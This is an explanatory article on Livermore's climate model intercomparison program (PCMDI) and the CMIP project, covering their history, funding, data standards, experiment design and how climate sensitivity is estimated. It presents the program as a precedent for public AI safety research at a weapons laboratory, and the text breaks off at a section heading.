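# Climate model comparison at Lawrence Livermore as a precedent for public AI safety research in a weapons laboratory

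## What is the climate model comparison program at Livermore?

The Program for Climate Model Diagnosis and Intercomparison (PCMDI) is a small research group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Since 1989 its scientists have compared climate models from research centres around the world, tested them against observations and helped make their output public. Much of this work supports the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which dozens of centres run the same experiments on their own models and share the results. Studies of those results provide much of the evidence in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments.

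Livermore exists chiefly to look after nuclear weapons, but for more than three decades it has also housed a climate program that handles open data, much of it from foreign models and for foreign users. That history bears on whether a weapons laboratory can host public AI safety research that foreigners and critics can use and trust. Research on making AI systems safe is public if outsiders can read, check and reuse its methods, data and results. A classified test of an AI model's knowledge of weapons doesn't qualify, even if it is useful for safety. People can use a laboratory's work without trusting the laboratory, since someone who distrusts Livermore can still download a British or Japanese climate simulation from its servers and ignore everything its own scientists write about it.

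### Climate models and why scientists compare them

A climate model is a computer program that simulates the atmosphere, oceans, land, ice and living things. It divides the planet into a grid of cells and calculates, in short time steps, how air, water, heat and radiation move between them. Much of the calculation follows the laws of motion and thermodynamics, but the cells are large. *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) puts the grid spacing at tens of degrees in early models and about a quarter of a degree now, or about 28 kilometres at the equator. A single cloud is much smaller than such a cell, so the model cannot compute it directly. Modellers instead write a simplified rule, called a parameterization, that estimates how much cloud a cell contains from quantities such as its average temperature and humidity.

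Each modelling group builds and runs its own climate model and, according to CMIP's overview, makes its own simplifications. Two carefully built models can therefore give different estimates of how much the Earth will warm. To find out which results depend on the simplifications, the groups run the same experiment with the same forcing. A forcing is an outside influence supplied to the model as input, such as greenhouse gas concentrations or particles from volcanoes. Any remaining differences come from the models themselves or from the random weather that every run produces.

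Robert Cess of Stony Brook University led an early comparison of this kind in the 1980s, using 19 versions of atmosphere models. Given the same change in sea surface temperature, the models responded very differently, and Cess's team traced most of the disagreement to clouds, which can amplify or damp a warming. Potter, Bader and colleagues quote the team's 1990 remark in *Celebrating Two Decades of the Program for Climate Model Diagnosis and Intercomparison*: "if only one model were available, we could not so confidently conclude" that clouds were a key issue. Researchers with a single model cannot tell from its results which part of the code another competent group would have written differently.

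Agreement among models is weaker evidence than it looks, because models can share a mistake. According to Dunne and colleagues, observed surface temperature trends in the tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean lie at the edge of or outside the range that the CMIP6 models simulated. Averaging the models helps somewhat. In an older fact sheet on PCMDI, the Department of Energy cites a 2008 analysis in which the average of many models usually had smaller errors than the individual models. But only measurements can expose an error that all the models share, so PCMDI has always compared models with observations as well as with one another.

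### Who owns, oversees and pays

The US Department of Energy owns the Livermore laboratory, and the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for nuclear weapons, oversees it. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2024) lists Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia as the three national security laboratories, which are also called weapons laboratories. NNSA handles day-to-day matters through a site office at each one, according to the National Academies' *The Structure of the Management Organizations*.

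Lawrence Livermore National Security, a company whose management team included Bechtel National and the University of California, has run the laboratory since October 2007 under a contract with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The laboratory traces this arrangement, in which the government owns the site and a contractor operates it, back to the Atomic Energy Commission. In its budget request for fiscal 2027, NNSA named five major endeavours, beginning with the upkeep of the nuclear stockpile, and climate research was not among them.

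PCMDI's main source of funds is another part of the same department, the Biological and Environmental Research (BER) program in the Office of Science, which funds civilian research. Within BER, according to PCMDI, the money comes from a program area for regional and global modelling in the division for earth and environmental sciences. Livermore is the host and employs the staff, while the Office of Science is the sponsor. PCMDI's website names BER in its account of the program's funding and, in the footer, names NNSA as the agency for which the contractor operates the laboratory. Host and sponsor have different missions and different chains of command, though both chains lead to the Secretary of Energy.

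CMIP is run by the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), an international body under the United Nations, rather than by any of these American bodies. The WCRP runs it through two committees, the CMIP Panel and an infrastructure panel that coordinates the data systems. CMIP compares models that join atmosphere, ocean, land and ice, whereas PCMDI's first large comparison, the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP), covered only atmosphere models. CMIP proceeds in numbered phases, each with new experiments and newer models, and CMIP7 is now under way. There was no formal CMIP4 because the planners went from three to five, partly to match the number of the next IPCC report.

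The IPCC comes last in the chain. Its authors assess what others have published; it does no research of its own and runs no models (IPCC 2024). Scientists and policymakers often use the names CMIP and IPCC interchangeably, a mistake that Durack, Taylor and colleagues correct at the start of their history of the project, *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)*. The planners of CMIP6 met in 2013, before anyone knew whether there would be a sixth IPCC report. The timetables still affect each other. CMIP7 includes a priority set of experiments, the Assessment Fast Track, which its designers want finished in time for the IPCC's seventh report.

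### What PCMDI did, and what others did

PCMDI scientists helped design the comparisons. According to *PCMDI Overview* (Hall, Lee and colleagues, 2024), they were founding members and chairs of the AMIP panel, founding members of the CMIP Panel and co-chairs of the infrastructure panel. The program also collects and checks forcing files so that modelling groups can start from the same inputs.

PCMDI put a good deal of its effort into data standards. Modelling groups used to store their output in different formats and under different names, so researchers had to convert it before they could compare models. PCMDI worked with researchers elsewhere on rules that fix the name, units and file layout of each variable, and it wrote software called CMOR that converts a group's output to match. CMOR is still in use, and CMIP's guidance for CMIP7 lists the version modelling groups need.

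PCMDI also kept the archive. Before CMIP5, it and its collaborators distributed all the data. The volume then became too large for them to handle, and since CMIP5 an international network of servers, the Earth System Grid Federation (ESGF), has stored and distributed the files. Durack and colleagues estimate that CMIP1 totaled about one gigabyte and CMIP6 more than 16 petabytes (16 million gigabytes). Livermore remained one of the network's main sites, and in spring 2025 CMIP said the Livermore server had the most complete CMIP6 archive. The laboratory shut down the server that July.

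PCMDI also evaluates climate models. It publishes free software, the PCMDI Metrics Package, that scores models against observations of monsoons, sea ice, El Niño and other phenomena. Users had downloaded it more than 33,000 times by August 2024. The program's scientists also use the CMIP archive for their own research, particularly on clouds and on separating human from natural causes of climate change.

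PCMDI wrote in 2022 that it led "aspects" of CMIP6. This is more accurate than the Department of Energy's description of CMIP as a notable product of PCMDI's leadership, which came close to crediting PCMDI with the whole project. Even in AMIP, an international working group organised the comparison, and PCMDI undertook to store the data and make them available. In CMIP6, 49 modelling groups contributed simulations, and each group chose which experiments to run beyond a small compulsory set. Durack and colleagues write that CMIP would end if the modelling groups stopped thinking it worth the effort. The project also has its own coordinating office, at a European Space Agency centre in Oxfordshire, England.

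PCMDI is also separate from E3SM, the Department of Energy's own climate model, which a different project led from Livermore develops. The E3SM (2023) team has used the PCMDI Metrics Package to evaluate its simulations, as any other modelling group might. News reports about "Livermore's climate work" can mean either project. Harvey (2026), in *Trump cuts threaten US role in global climate modeling*, describes two American contributions that come through the Energy Department: the simulations of the modelling group at Livermore, and the department's work on data standards and storage. In March 2026 she found the future of both in CMIP7 unclear.

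Most accounts of who did what come from people who took part. *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)*, the most detailed history, lists Paul Durack and Karl Taylor first among its authors. Both worked at PCMDI when they wrote it, and one of its referees, Ben Santer, is a former member of the program. In the public discussion of the paper, the climate scientist Bjorn Stevens praised the documentation but called the tone "needlessly self congratulatory". He questioned the scientific value of CMIP's growth after its third phase but did not object to the description of PCMDI's role. The history is therefore a safer guide to who did the work than to how much the work achieved.

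### Size and chronology

PCMDI is small. Its staff page listed 16 people at Livermore on 25 August 2025: a project leader, ten research scientists, a postdoctoral researcher, two computer scientists, a systems manager and an administrator. The page also listed 15 collaborators at universities and other laboratories, and five affiliated scientists at Livermore. Harvey reported that Durack, one of the 16, had left for a government department in Western Australia by March 2026.

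CMIP has moved on to its next phase, CMIP7. ESGF opened its new system to CMIP7 model data in June 2026. By November, researchers from Britain and Germany were presenting results from data that groups had submitted or were about to submit. *All things CMIP7* (2026), from the European high-resolution climate modeling project EERIE, records the seminar where they spoke.

| Year | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
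| 1989 | The Department of Energy founds PCMDI at Livermore; AMIP begins | Durack and colleagues |
| 1995 | A WCRP working group establishes CMIP | CMIP |
| 2004 | CMIP3 begins, the phase that opened model output to anyone with internet access | Durack and colleagues |
| 2007 | The IPCC releases its fourth assessment report, for which PCMDI had collected and distributed the model data | Potter and colleagues |
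| 2011 | CMIP5 begins, with ESGF distributing the data | Durack and colleagues |
| 2018 | CMIP6 begins | Durack and colleagues |
| 2025 | Livermore shuts down its ESGF data server on 29 July | CMIP |
| 2026 | ESGF opens to CMIP7 model data in June | CMIP |

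## Why did a weapons laboratory take on climate model comparison?

The Department of Energy put PCMDI at Livermore in 1989 because the site already had a group of atmospheric scientists and a supercomputer centre for unclassified research. Both had roots in weapons work. But the idea for the program came from outside the laboratory, and the people who later described the choice of Livermore did not mention the weapons mission as a reason.

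### From explosions to the atmosphere

Weapons scientists had a practical reason to study the atmosphere, because wind carries the fallout from nuclear tests. The historian Paul Edwards showed in *Entangled histories* (2012) that the networks used to track the radioactive plume from the Fukushima reactor accident descend from systems for following fallout. The tests also left radioactive carbon in the air, and scientists learned a good deal about the carbon cycle by tracing that carbon through the oceans and living things.

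The mathematics overlapped too. Weapons designers have to calculate how shock waves move through fluids, much as meteorologists calculate how air moves around the globe. According to Edwards, the earliest global climate models used numerical methods very similar to those weapons designers used.

At Livermore, Cecil "Chuck" Leith moved from weapons work to modeling the atmosphere. He had worked on the Manhattan Project, joined the laboratory when it opened in 1952, and wrote programs that simulated thermonuclear explosions on a computer with a memory of a thousand words. In *An Interview with Chuck Leith* (1994), he told George Michael, a former colleague, that around 1958 he finished another large explosion code and began to wonder whether the work had a future, partly because governments were discussing a ban on nuclear tests. Livermore was also expecting a new computer, the LARC, which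 was supposed to be about ten times faster than anything it had. Leith admitted to meteorologists that he knew little about the atmosphere, but he would soon have the faster machine, and they encouraged him to go ahead.

Leith spent part of the summer of 1960 at a meteorological institute in Stockholm, writing the code, and started running it soon after the LARC arrived that October. The first version had five layers and a grid spacing of five degrees. It covered the Equator to 60 degrees north, where Leith put an artificial wall to avoid the awkward geometry near the pole. *At the dawn of global climate modeling* (Hamilton, 2020) concludes that it was apparently the first model of its type to include a water cycle, in which water evaporates, travels and condenses.

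Livermore's director, the physicist Edward Teller, supported the project. Edwards's short history, *The Livermore Atmospheric Model (LAM)*, attributes this to Teller's long interest in weather modification. Hamilton is more cautious, noting that Leith never explained Teller's interest and that Teller had given a talk on warming from carbon dioxide as early as 1957. Leith implied that he was more or less free to choose his subject, so the laboratory's first atmosphere model seems to have come more from Leith's curiosity than from a sponsor's plan.

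Leith's atmosphere model was not secret, but outsiders saw little of it beyond a film. Leith showed this animation of the simulated weather at his talks, and some colleagues accused him of showmanship. The work impressed Warren Washington, among others, according to the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, where he was about to build a model. But Leith published no description of his model until 1965, and Hamilton found almost no results from it in the journals, so other scientists could check very little of it. Michael MacCracken, Leith's graduate student, suggested two reasons to Hamilton for the lack of publications. The laboratory had no culture that valued journal articles, and it was hard to produce graphics good enough to print.

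Leith dropped the model in about 1965 and left for Colorado three years later. MacCracken wrote his doctoral thesis on a simplified version, which averaged the atmosphere around each circle of latitude, and went on to work on climate at Livermore. In an October 1996 article, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory said it had done climate research for three decades and traced its expertise to simulating explosions and modelling fallout. It also said that keeping climate modellers on staff made sense for a weapons laboratory because their work advanced techniques for programming the newest computers, and its other programs needed those techniques too.

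Climate models became relevant to weapons policy in the 1980s, when scientists asked whether a nuclear war could cause a climatic catastrophe, a "nuclear winter". Livermore's modellers worked on the question too. Edwards (2016), in *Knowledge Infrastructures for a Changing Planet*, describes nuclear winter as a major political issue of the decade. He had argued in 2012 that without climate models, neither scientists nor political leaders would have grasped how far nuclear weapons threatened species other than our own.

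### The carbon dioxide plan and FANGIO

The money for model comparison came from the department's energy side. Because the department was concerned with fossil fuels, it had an obvious interest in the effects of their carbon dioxide. In the early 1980s its Carbon Dioxide Research Division adopted a plan to model, detect and observe the resulting changes in climate. Durack and colleagues cite a 1983 document by Michael Riches, a department official, as the source for the plan. The department also commissioned six reports on the state of knowledge, one of which MacCracken co-edited. The reports drew attention to the uncertainties in atmosphere models several years before the IPCC was founded.

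An early international comparison, begun in 1982, showed how large those uncertainties were. It tested radiation codes, the parts of a climate model that calculate how gases absorb and emit heat. Even for a cloudless sky, the codes disagreed about infrared radiation by 30 to 70 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air changes the Earth's heat balance by only about 4 watts per square metre. The participants recommended testing models against measurements, and in January 1989 the department started a measurement program that reused much of a proposal from this work.

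The comparison of whole atmosphere models that Robert Cess led began in 1984. Its name was FANGIO, for Feedback Analysis of GCMs and Intercomparison with Observations. (A GCM, or general circulation model, simulates the movement of the atmosphere or ocean over the whole globe.) The obvious way to compare such models would have been to double the carbon dioxide in each and wait until it stopped warming, but that took a great deal of computer time. Potter and colleagues describe how Cess worked the other way round. The modellers set the warming in advance and measured its effect on the heat balance:

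1. Each group ran its model with the sea surface 2°C colder than normal, and again with it 2°C warmer. To keep things simple, it was always July in the simulation.
2. The group then calculated how much the balance between absorbed sunlight and heat escaping to space had changed between the two runs.
3. The temperature change divided by the change in net heat loss gave the model's sensitivity.

To illustrate the last step with invented numbers, suppose the surface is 4°C warmer in the second run and the planet loses 8 watts per square metre more. That is 2 watts for each degree. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 4 watts per square metre, so it would warm this model by about 2°C. If another model loses only 4 watts more for the same 4°C, the doubling would warm it by about 4°C.

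Cess's team traced the spread in the results largely to clouds. Differences between simulated oceans couldn't explain it, because the sea temperatures were prescribed. Clouds reflect sunlight and hold in heat, and the models differed in how warming altered the balance between the two. The team reported on 14 models in 1989 and 19 in 1990. Twenty years later, Cess said at PCMDI's anniversary meeting that the range of sensitivities still showed no sign of narrowing.

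FANGIO could show where models disagreed but was less useful for finding out which model was right. The models simulated a permanent July in which all the seas warmed by the same amount, so scientists could not check the results against weather records. The modeling groups also supplied little output, mainly averages for the globe and for bands of latitude. AMIP later had models simulate a real decade using observed sea temperatures, so that scientists could compare the results with what had happened.

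The people involved in FANGIO largely carried over into PCMDI. Riches, from the sponsor's side, helped write FANGIO's 1989 paper, as did Gerald Potter and Karl Taylor, who both worked at PCMDI.

### Gates's proposal

W. Lawrence Gates, who founded PCMDI, had worked on climate at the University of California, Los Angeles, the RAND Corporation and Oregon State University. According to Washington, Gates "really" took charge of a 1975 National Academy of Sciences report that called for a national climate research program with international coordination. The report was also one of the first to present results from different climate models side by side. In 1984 Gates and Potter published a comparison of how two atmosphere models responded to the seasons.

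Such efforts were still isolated in the late 1980s, according to *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project* (Touzé-Peiffer, Barberousse and Le Treut, 2020). The Canadian modeller George Boer recalled at the anniversary meeting that in the early days analysis was often minimal, observations were hard to obtain, and modellers were often "fiercely protective" of their results. Many people also doubted the need for several climate models.

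Two compatible accounts describe what happened next. According to Potter and colleagues, Gates took a plan for organising comparisons and recording how the models differed to the Office of Energy Research, as the Office of Science was then called. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues give the WCRP a larger role. They say its Joint Scientific Committee wanted a systematic comparison and, under Gates's leadership, persuaded the department to provide Livermore's computers. A participant co-wrote each account. Riches, who with a colleague started PCMDI's funding in 1989, contributed to the first, and Hervé Le Treut, a co-author of the 1989 FANGIO paper, contributed to the second. In both accounts, Gates, a climate scientist from outside Livermore, took the proposal to a civilian office.

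Potter and colleagues say that the department chose Livermore "in part" for its computing and for its existing atmospheric group, which had a wide range of expertise. Durack and colleagues give the same two reasons. The weapons laboratories' need for new work at the end of the Cold War is a poor explanation for the founding, because the carbon dioxide plan and FANGIO date from the first half of the 1980s, and PCMDI opened two years before the Soviet Union collapsed. That need may have helped the program grow. Edwards describes how the laboratories turned some of their equipment and expertise to climate research after the Cold War.

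### Computer time as an invitation

The computing centre had begun in 1974 as a service for fusion energy research. NERSC, as the centre is now called, describes itself as the first unclassified supercomputer centre. James Decker, a former senior Department of Energy official, told Thomas (2023) in an oral history that Alvin Trivelpiece, the assistant director for research in the Atomic Energy Commission's fusion program, knew what large computers had done for the weapons program and wanted something similar for fusion researchers around the country. Many people doubted that it would work. The commission placed the centre at Livermore, which had a large fusion program of its own, and in 1983 the department opened it to all fields funded by the Office of Energy Research.

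Climate modellers badly needed such machines. AMIP called for ten-year simulations, and according to Durack and colleagues, many of the models had never before had the chance to run for longer than one year. With the department's support, PCMDI offered computer time at Livermore to any group that wanted to run its simulation there, and help with the cost of a visit by one of its members (Gates, 1992). Twelve groups took up the offer. They stored their output on the same system, which must have made it much easier for PCMDI to collect data from modellers who were used to keeping it to themselves.

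PCMDI wrote in 1996 that the department's money had enabled many groups to take part that would otherwise have lacked the resources. About 30 groups had joined by then, which was most of the world's global modelling centres. PCMDI's list, *Modeling Groups Participating in AMIP I*, includes centres in Melbourne, Tokyo, Toulouse and Victoria. Only 12 groups ran their models at Livermore, so free computer time cannot explain why the others, more than half of the total, joined.

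### Why the computing centre left

In 1996 the department moved the centre to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a civilian laboratory next to the University of California's Berkeley campus. The best account of the decision is GAO's *Relocation of Energy's Supercomputer* (1995), a letter to a member of Congress from the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies. Early in fiscal 1995 the Energy Research program informally asked Berkeley's director whether it would save money to run the centre there. The first estimates suggested that it would, and in April 1995 the program asked both laboratories for proposals that addressed six criteria:

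- the benefits to the Energy Research program
- savings that would let the centre run on 15 to 20 percent less money from fiscal 1997
- the effect on research missions through collaboration inside and outside the laboratory
- the commitment of the laboratory's management
- the technical approach and its feasibility
- a proven ability to take up new technology for energy research computing

The list does not include Livermore's weapons work, secrecy, or access for foreign users. Two panels with outside experts assessed the proposals, one after the other, and the department announced its choice in November.

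Cost doesn't explain the result. Livermore proposed to run the centre for $37.8 million a year and Berkeley for $38.4 million, with about ten more staff, and Berkeley expected the move to cost another $4.4 million. A department official told GAO that the savings target was a limit both laboratories had to meet, and that he expected the centre to perform better technically at Berkeley. GAO did not examine how well the proposals met the other five criteria, so we can't tell from its letter which of them was decisive.

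Berkeley explained that computing would benefit from being close to science. *New High Performance Computing Center established at Berkeley Lab* (Kahn, 1995) quotes the lab's director, Charles Shank, on the chance to "integrate science and computing", and mentions the nearby campus and mathematics institute. According to a later Berkeley Lab history, the department reinvented the centre by adding "intellectual resources" to the machines. Both accounts come from the lab that won the centre.

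The weapons setting may still have mattered indirectly, through the budget. GAO noted that Berkeley got most of its money from the Energy Research program, while Livermore got most of its money from Defense Programs, then the department's weapons arm. The centre's civilian sponsor, Energy Research, was therefore moving it to a laboratory that it already funded. Berkeley's deputy director, Pier Oddone, told a users' meeting in January 1996 that his laboratory's contacts with Energy Research managers would help the centre.

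*ERSUG Meeting Minutes* (Fong, Stevens and Kendall, 1996) records that Bruce Cohen warned Berkeley not to let the centre look like Berkeley's own facility. At Livermore the centre had stood apart from the rest of the laboratory, which had reassured users that it served the whole country. The remark is weak evidence about people who disliked working with a weapons laboratory, since they were less likely to attend a meeting of the centre's users.

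Livermore lost the centre, which had accounted for $56 million of the $118 million the laboratory received from the Energy Research program in fiscal 1995. Simon and Kramer (1997) report in *State of NERSC Address* that the main computer and the stored data moved in May 1996 and that the staff had followed by June. PCMDI stayed at Livermore, although one of the two reasons for putting it there had gone. Researchers could reach the centre over a network, and Livermore had other machines. In the October 1996 article, the laboratory reported that its climate modellers had just run 20 simulations for AMIP on parallel computers there. For future computing resources, it pointed to what it was learning from ASCI, the department's program for simulating nuclear weapons.

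## How does a climate model comparison work?

The organisers of a climate model comparison have to settle the experiment, inputs, list of results and file format in advance, because one run can occupy a supercomputer for weeks. After the runs, scientists who did not help build the models do most of the analysis.

For example, every CMIP6 group had to run an experiment in which it suddenly quadrupled the carbon dioxide in its model's atmosphere. The results surprised climate scientists because several of the new models warmed more than any model in the previous phase.

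### From a question to an experiment

Like FANGIO, the experiment examines climate sensitivity, which is how much the Earth would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. If one group raised carbon dioxide slowly and another quickly, nobody could tell whether their results differed because of the models or only because of the procedures.

CMIP6 therefore fixed the procedure. CEDA's *abrupt quadrupling of CO2 (abrupt-4xCO2)*, an entry in the official request from a British data centre, specifies that the group should raise carbon dioxide at once to four times its 1850 level and hold it there for 150 years, changing nothing else. Such a large jump makes the effect of carbon dioxide stand out from the random weather in the simulation, though no one expects it to happen in the real atmosphere.

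The group also needs a baseline, a control run in which conditions stay as they were in 1850. The model has to settle before the control run can start. An Australian group preparing for CMIP7 planned to run its model for about 1,000 simulated years first, according to The Wire's *Earth's running a temperature*. Even a settled model may still drift slightly. *Overview of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project Phase 6 (CMIP6) experimental design* (Eyring, Bony and colleagues, 2016) therefore requires the control run to continue for as long as the experiment that branches from it. Analysts can then subtract the drift instead of mistaking it for an effect of carbon dioxide.

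The quadrupling run needs only one new input, but a simulation of the years since 1850 needs many, including greenhouse gases, land use, sunlight and the particles from volcanic eruptions. In CMIP5 the groups chose much of this forcing data themselves. Durack and colleagues cite two American models, from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and NASA, whose historical simulations used different records of the sun's output, volcanic particles and land use. To make the inputs match, the organisers of CMIP6 set up input4MIPs, a shared collection of forcing data, in 2016.

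When every group uses the same historical records as inputs, the spread of the results no longer reflects the uncertainty in those records. Eyring and colleagues accepted this limitation in the main runs and left other inputs to supplementary runs. Identical inputs also don't produce the same heating in every model, because each model does its own calculation of how much heat a given amount of carbon dioxide traps.

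### Choosing what to save

A climate model calculates far more numbers than anyone could store, so the organisers list the quantities, or variables, that each group should save, and say how often to save them. AMIP's list had 32 variables, which PCMDI, the modellers and other scientists settled in long negotiations. The lists grew as more people wanted to use the results. Durack and colleagues give these totals:

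| Comparison | Planning began | Experiments | Variables requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIP1 | 1989 | 1 | 32 |
| AMIP2 | 1993 | 1 | 114 |
| CMIP1 | 1995 | 1 | 23 |
| CMIP2 | 1997 | 2 | 28 |
| CMIP3 | 2003 | 12 | 143 |
| CMIP5 | 2008 | 37 | 986 |
| CMIP6 | 2013 | 322 | 2,062 |

A board representing researchers on climate impacts and adaptation asked for 477 variables in CMIP6. The number of experiments also grew. In 2016 Eyring and colleagues counted about 190 proposed experiments, which would take 40,000 simulated years. By March 2020 there were 322, including simulations of how the Covid lockdowns affected the climate.

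No group supplied 185 of the 2,062 variables, and only one or two groups supplied another 377. A variable from a single group is of little use for comparing models, so the group that produced it largely wasted its effort. The share that nobody supplied rose from 4 percent in CMIP5 to 9 percent in CMIP6. Durack and colleagues blame this partly on a tight timetable and on a list too long for the modelling centres or the coordinators to review carefully. Still, 1,500 variables each came from at least three groups, up from about 670 in CMIP5, so the longer list also produced much more usable data.

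Organisers had cut variables from the list before. After AMIP2 they dropped a set of statistics on how pairs of quantities vary together, because the modelling groups thought too few people used them to justify computing them. After CMIP3 they dropped some indices of extreme weather that had proved hard to calculate. For CMIP7 the organisers ask for a reason to include a variable. *CMIP7 data request* (2026), which covers the part of the list on the Earth system, ties the variables to scientific "opportunities", each describing particular experiments and uses for the data. Modelling groups and research consortia submitted these opportunities after a public consultation.

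### Running the model and converting the output

Each group then runs the experiment, usually on its own computers. E3SM's *DECKv1 abrupt-4xCO2* logs one such run of the Department of Energy's own model. The first 19 simulated years took about 47.5 hours on 285 nodes of a supercomputer. At that pace, 150 years would take nearly 16 days, and a 500-year control run would take more than seven weeks. A group may also repeat an experiment from slightly different starting conditions to see how much of the result is due to chance. CMIP6 required only one historical simulation, but E3SM's *v1 DECK simulations (low-res, water cycle)* lists a goal of three to five.

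The group then has to convert its output to the common format. By 1997 the comparison archives held tens of thousands of files in the centres' own formats. Modellers now describe such data using shared rules called the Climate and Forecast (CF) conventions. The rules apply to netCDF files, which store the numbers and their description together. The description gives the units and the position and size of the grid cells, and can also specify whether a value is, for instance, a monthly average. CF has a list of about 4,900 standard names for physical quantities, so that two groups can't use the same name for different things. The first version of the conventions appeared in October 2003, after several earlier efforts merged, and CMIP adopted them from CMIP3 onwards. Volunteers maintain the conventions, and other sciences now use them.

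CF doesn't cover everything a comparison needs, such as what to call an experiment, so CMIP has controlled vocabularies, which are closed lists of permitted terms. Surface temperature is always "ts" and precipitation is always "pr". The experiment with quadrupled carbon dioxide is "abrupt-4xCO2", and WCRP-CMIP's *CMIP6_CVs* has separate entries for similar experiments that double or halve the gas. The labels in E3SM's *CMIP6 abrupt-4xCO2 metadata* identify the experiment, the control run it branched from and the model version. Four numbers distinguish this run from any others the group makes of the same experiment, for example with different starting conditions or altered physics.

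The vocabularies only work if everyone uses the same version. In earlier phases, different parts of the data system kept their own copies, which became inconsistent and confused some users. For CMIP6, the organisers put a single reference version online in a form that both people and programs can read.

Meeting these requirements saves work for the people who use the data, but it adds work for the modelling groups. In CMIP3 the groups had to rewrite their output in a format that some of them had never used. PCMDI's Climate Model Output Rewriter (CMOR) does part of this conversion. It comes with tables of the requested variables and writes each variable to its own file with the required names, coordinates and labels. Modellers now call the whole conversion "CMORization", even when they use other software.

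### Checking

Software can check whether a file follows the rules, but a correctly labelled file may still contain badly simulated clouds. Many of the worse errors are found only when someone uses the data. In CMIP3, user reports led to the withdrawal of every simulation from one modelling centre because its model had a serious bug.

CMIP6 had an online register of errors. When Durack and colleagues wrote, it had more than 460 entries, and the groups responsible had resolved more than half of them. But fewer than a quarter of the CMIP6 groups used the register, so a model may have no entries only because its group never reported any errors. Since July 2023 any user has been able to submit an error, and the group that supplied the data reviews it.

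Descriptions of the models themselves have been harder to get. The documentation systems for CMIP5 and CMIP6 both arrived late, so researchers studying how a model's structure affected its results had to piece descriptions together from public sources. CMIP7 requires a standard description. *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science* (Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also describes a new open tool that quickly compares a model's output with observations.

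After these steps the group publishes its files for anyone to download. AMIP began with 26 teams that each studied one aspect of the simulations. Today most of the analysis takes place outside the centres that built the models.

### The core experiments

Of CMIP6's 322 experiments, Eyring and colleagues made only five compulsory:

| Experiment | What the group simulates | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
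| Atmosphere only | 1979 to 2014, with observed sea temperatures and sea ice | 36 years |
| Control | Constant conditions of 1850 | 500 years |
| Abrupt quadrupling | Four times the carbon dioxide of 1850, all at once | 150 years |
| Gradual increase | Carbon dioxide rising by 1 percent a year | 150 years |
| Historical | 1850 to 2014, with human and natural forcings | 165 years |

That comes to about 1,000 simulated years. Organisers call the first four experiments the DECK, for Diagnostic, Evaluation and Characterization of Klima. They chose experiments that modelling centres already run when developing a model, and they intend to change them as little as possible so that scientists can compare today's models with those from earlier phases.

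The atmosphere-only run repeats AMIP's old experiment over a longer period. If a model still gets rainfall wrong when it is given the observed ocean temperatures, the error must come from its atmosphere or land. In the run with a gradual increase, carbon dioxide rises by 1 percent a year and doubles in about 70 years. That run shows how much the surface has warmed by then, while the oceans are still taking up heat. Researchers can compare the historical run with a century and a half of measurements.

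CMIP7 keeps the same experiments and adds to them. Dunne and colleagues moved the historical run into the DECK and extended it to 2021. They also made three 30-year runs of the atmosphere compulsory. These runs hold the sea surface at its pre-industrial temperature to measure how much heat a change in the inputs traps in each model. They recommend running the quadrupling experiment for 300 years instead of 150.

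Most earlier simulations took the concentration of carbon dioxide as an input. CMIP7 also encourages groups to supply emissions instead, if their models can calculate how much of the gas the land and oceans absorb. Emissions are closer to what governments decide about, but using them adds a source of error because the model has to calculate the concentration itself. In CMIP6, historical simulations that used emissions produced concentrations for 2014 that ranged from 15 parts per million too low to 20 too high.

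CMIP7 is also meant to reduce the demands on modelling groups. In CMIP6, the experiments looked like one enormous request, and many groups hurried to finish everything in time for the next IPCC report. Only the DECK is compulsory in CMIP7. The Assessment Fast Track experiments are optional, and other projects can set their own timetables. Dingley and colleagues expect more than 30 centres to contribute over five million gigabytes of data.

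### How the quadrupling run gives a climate sensitivity

An analyst needs two numbers from each simulated year. The first, ΔT, is how much warmer the average surface air is than in the control run. The second, N, is the planet's energy imbalance: the sunlight it absorbs minus the energy it sends back to space as heat, also compared with the control run and measured in watts per square metre. They are related approximately by this equation:

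N = F − λΔT

F is the radiative forcing, the extra heat that the added carbon dioxide traps before the surface warms. Lambda (λ) is the extra energy the planet loses to space for each degree of warming, which FANGIO had estimated from its pairs of July runs.

At the start ΔT is close to zero, so N is close to F. As the surface warms, the planet loses more energy and N shrinks. The warming stops when N reaches zero, at ΔT = F/λ. A quadrupling of carbon dioxide is two doublings, and each adds roughly the same forcing, so one doubling causes about half the warming, or F/(2λ).

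The model doesn't reach its final warming in 150 years, because the deep ocean keeps taking up heat for much longer. The analyst therefore plots one point for each year, with ΔT on the horizontal axis and N on the vertical axis, and fits a straight line through the points. The line meets the vertical axis at F and falls by λ for each degree of warming. Extending the line to the horizontal axis gives the final warming.

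Here are two invented models as an illustration:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| F, in watts per square metre | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| λ, in watts per square metre per degree | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| N when the surface has warmed by 2°C | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| N when the surface has warmed by 4°C | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| Final warming for quadrupled carbon dioxide | 6.2°C | 10.6°C |
| Final warming for doubled carbon dioxide | 3.1°C | 5.3°C |

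The two models differ only in λ, and a small difference in λ changes the warming more when λ is small. If λ were 0.1 lower in each model, the warming from a doubling of CO₂ would rise by about 0.3°C in model A and 0.9°C in model B.

The method usually underestimates climate sensitivity, because in many models λ gets smaller as the warming proceeds and the points bend away from a straight line. Specialists therefore call the result the "effective" climate sensitivity. The longer run in CMIP7 should give a better estimate. The new runs with fixed sea surface temperatures help estimate F, because ΔT hardly changes and N is close to F without any fitted line.

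### Why some CMIP6 models ran hot

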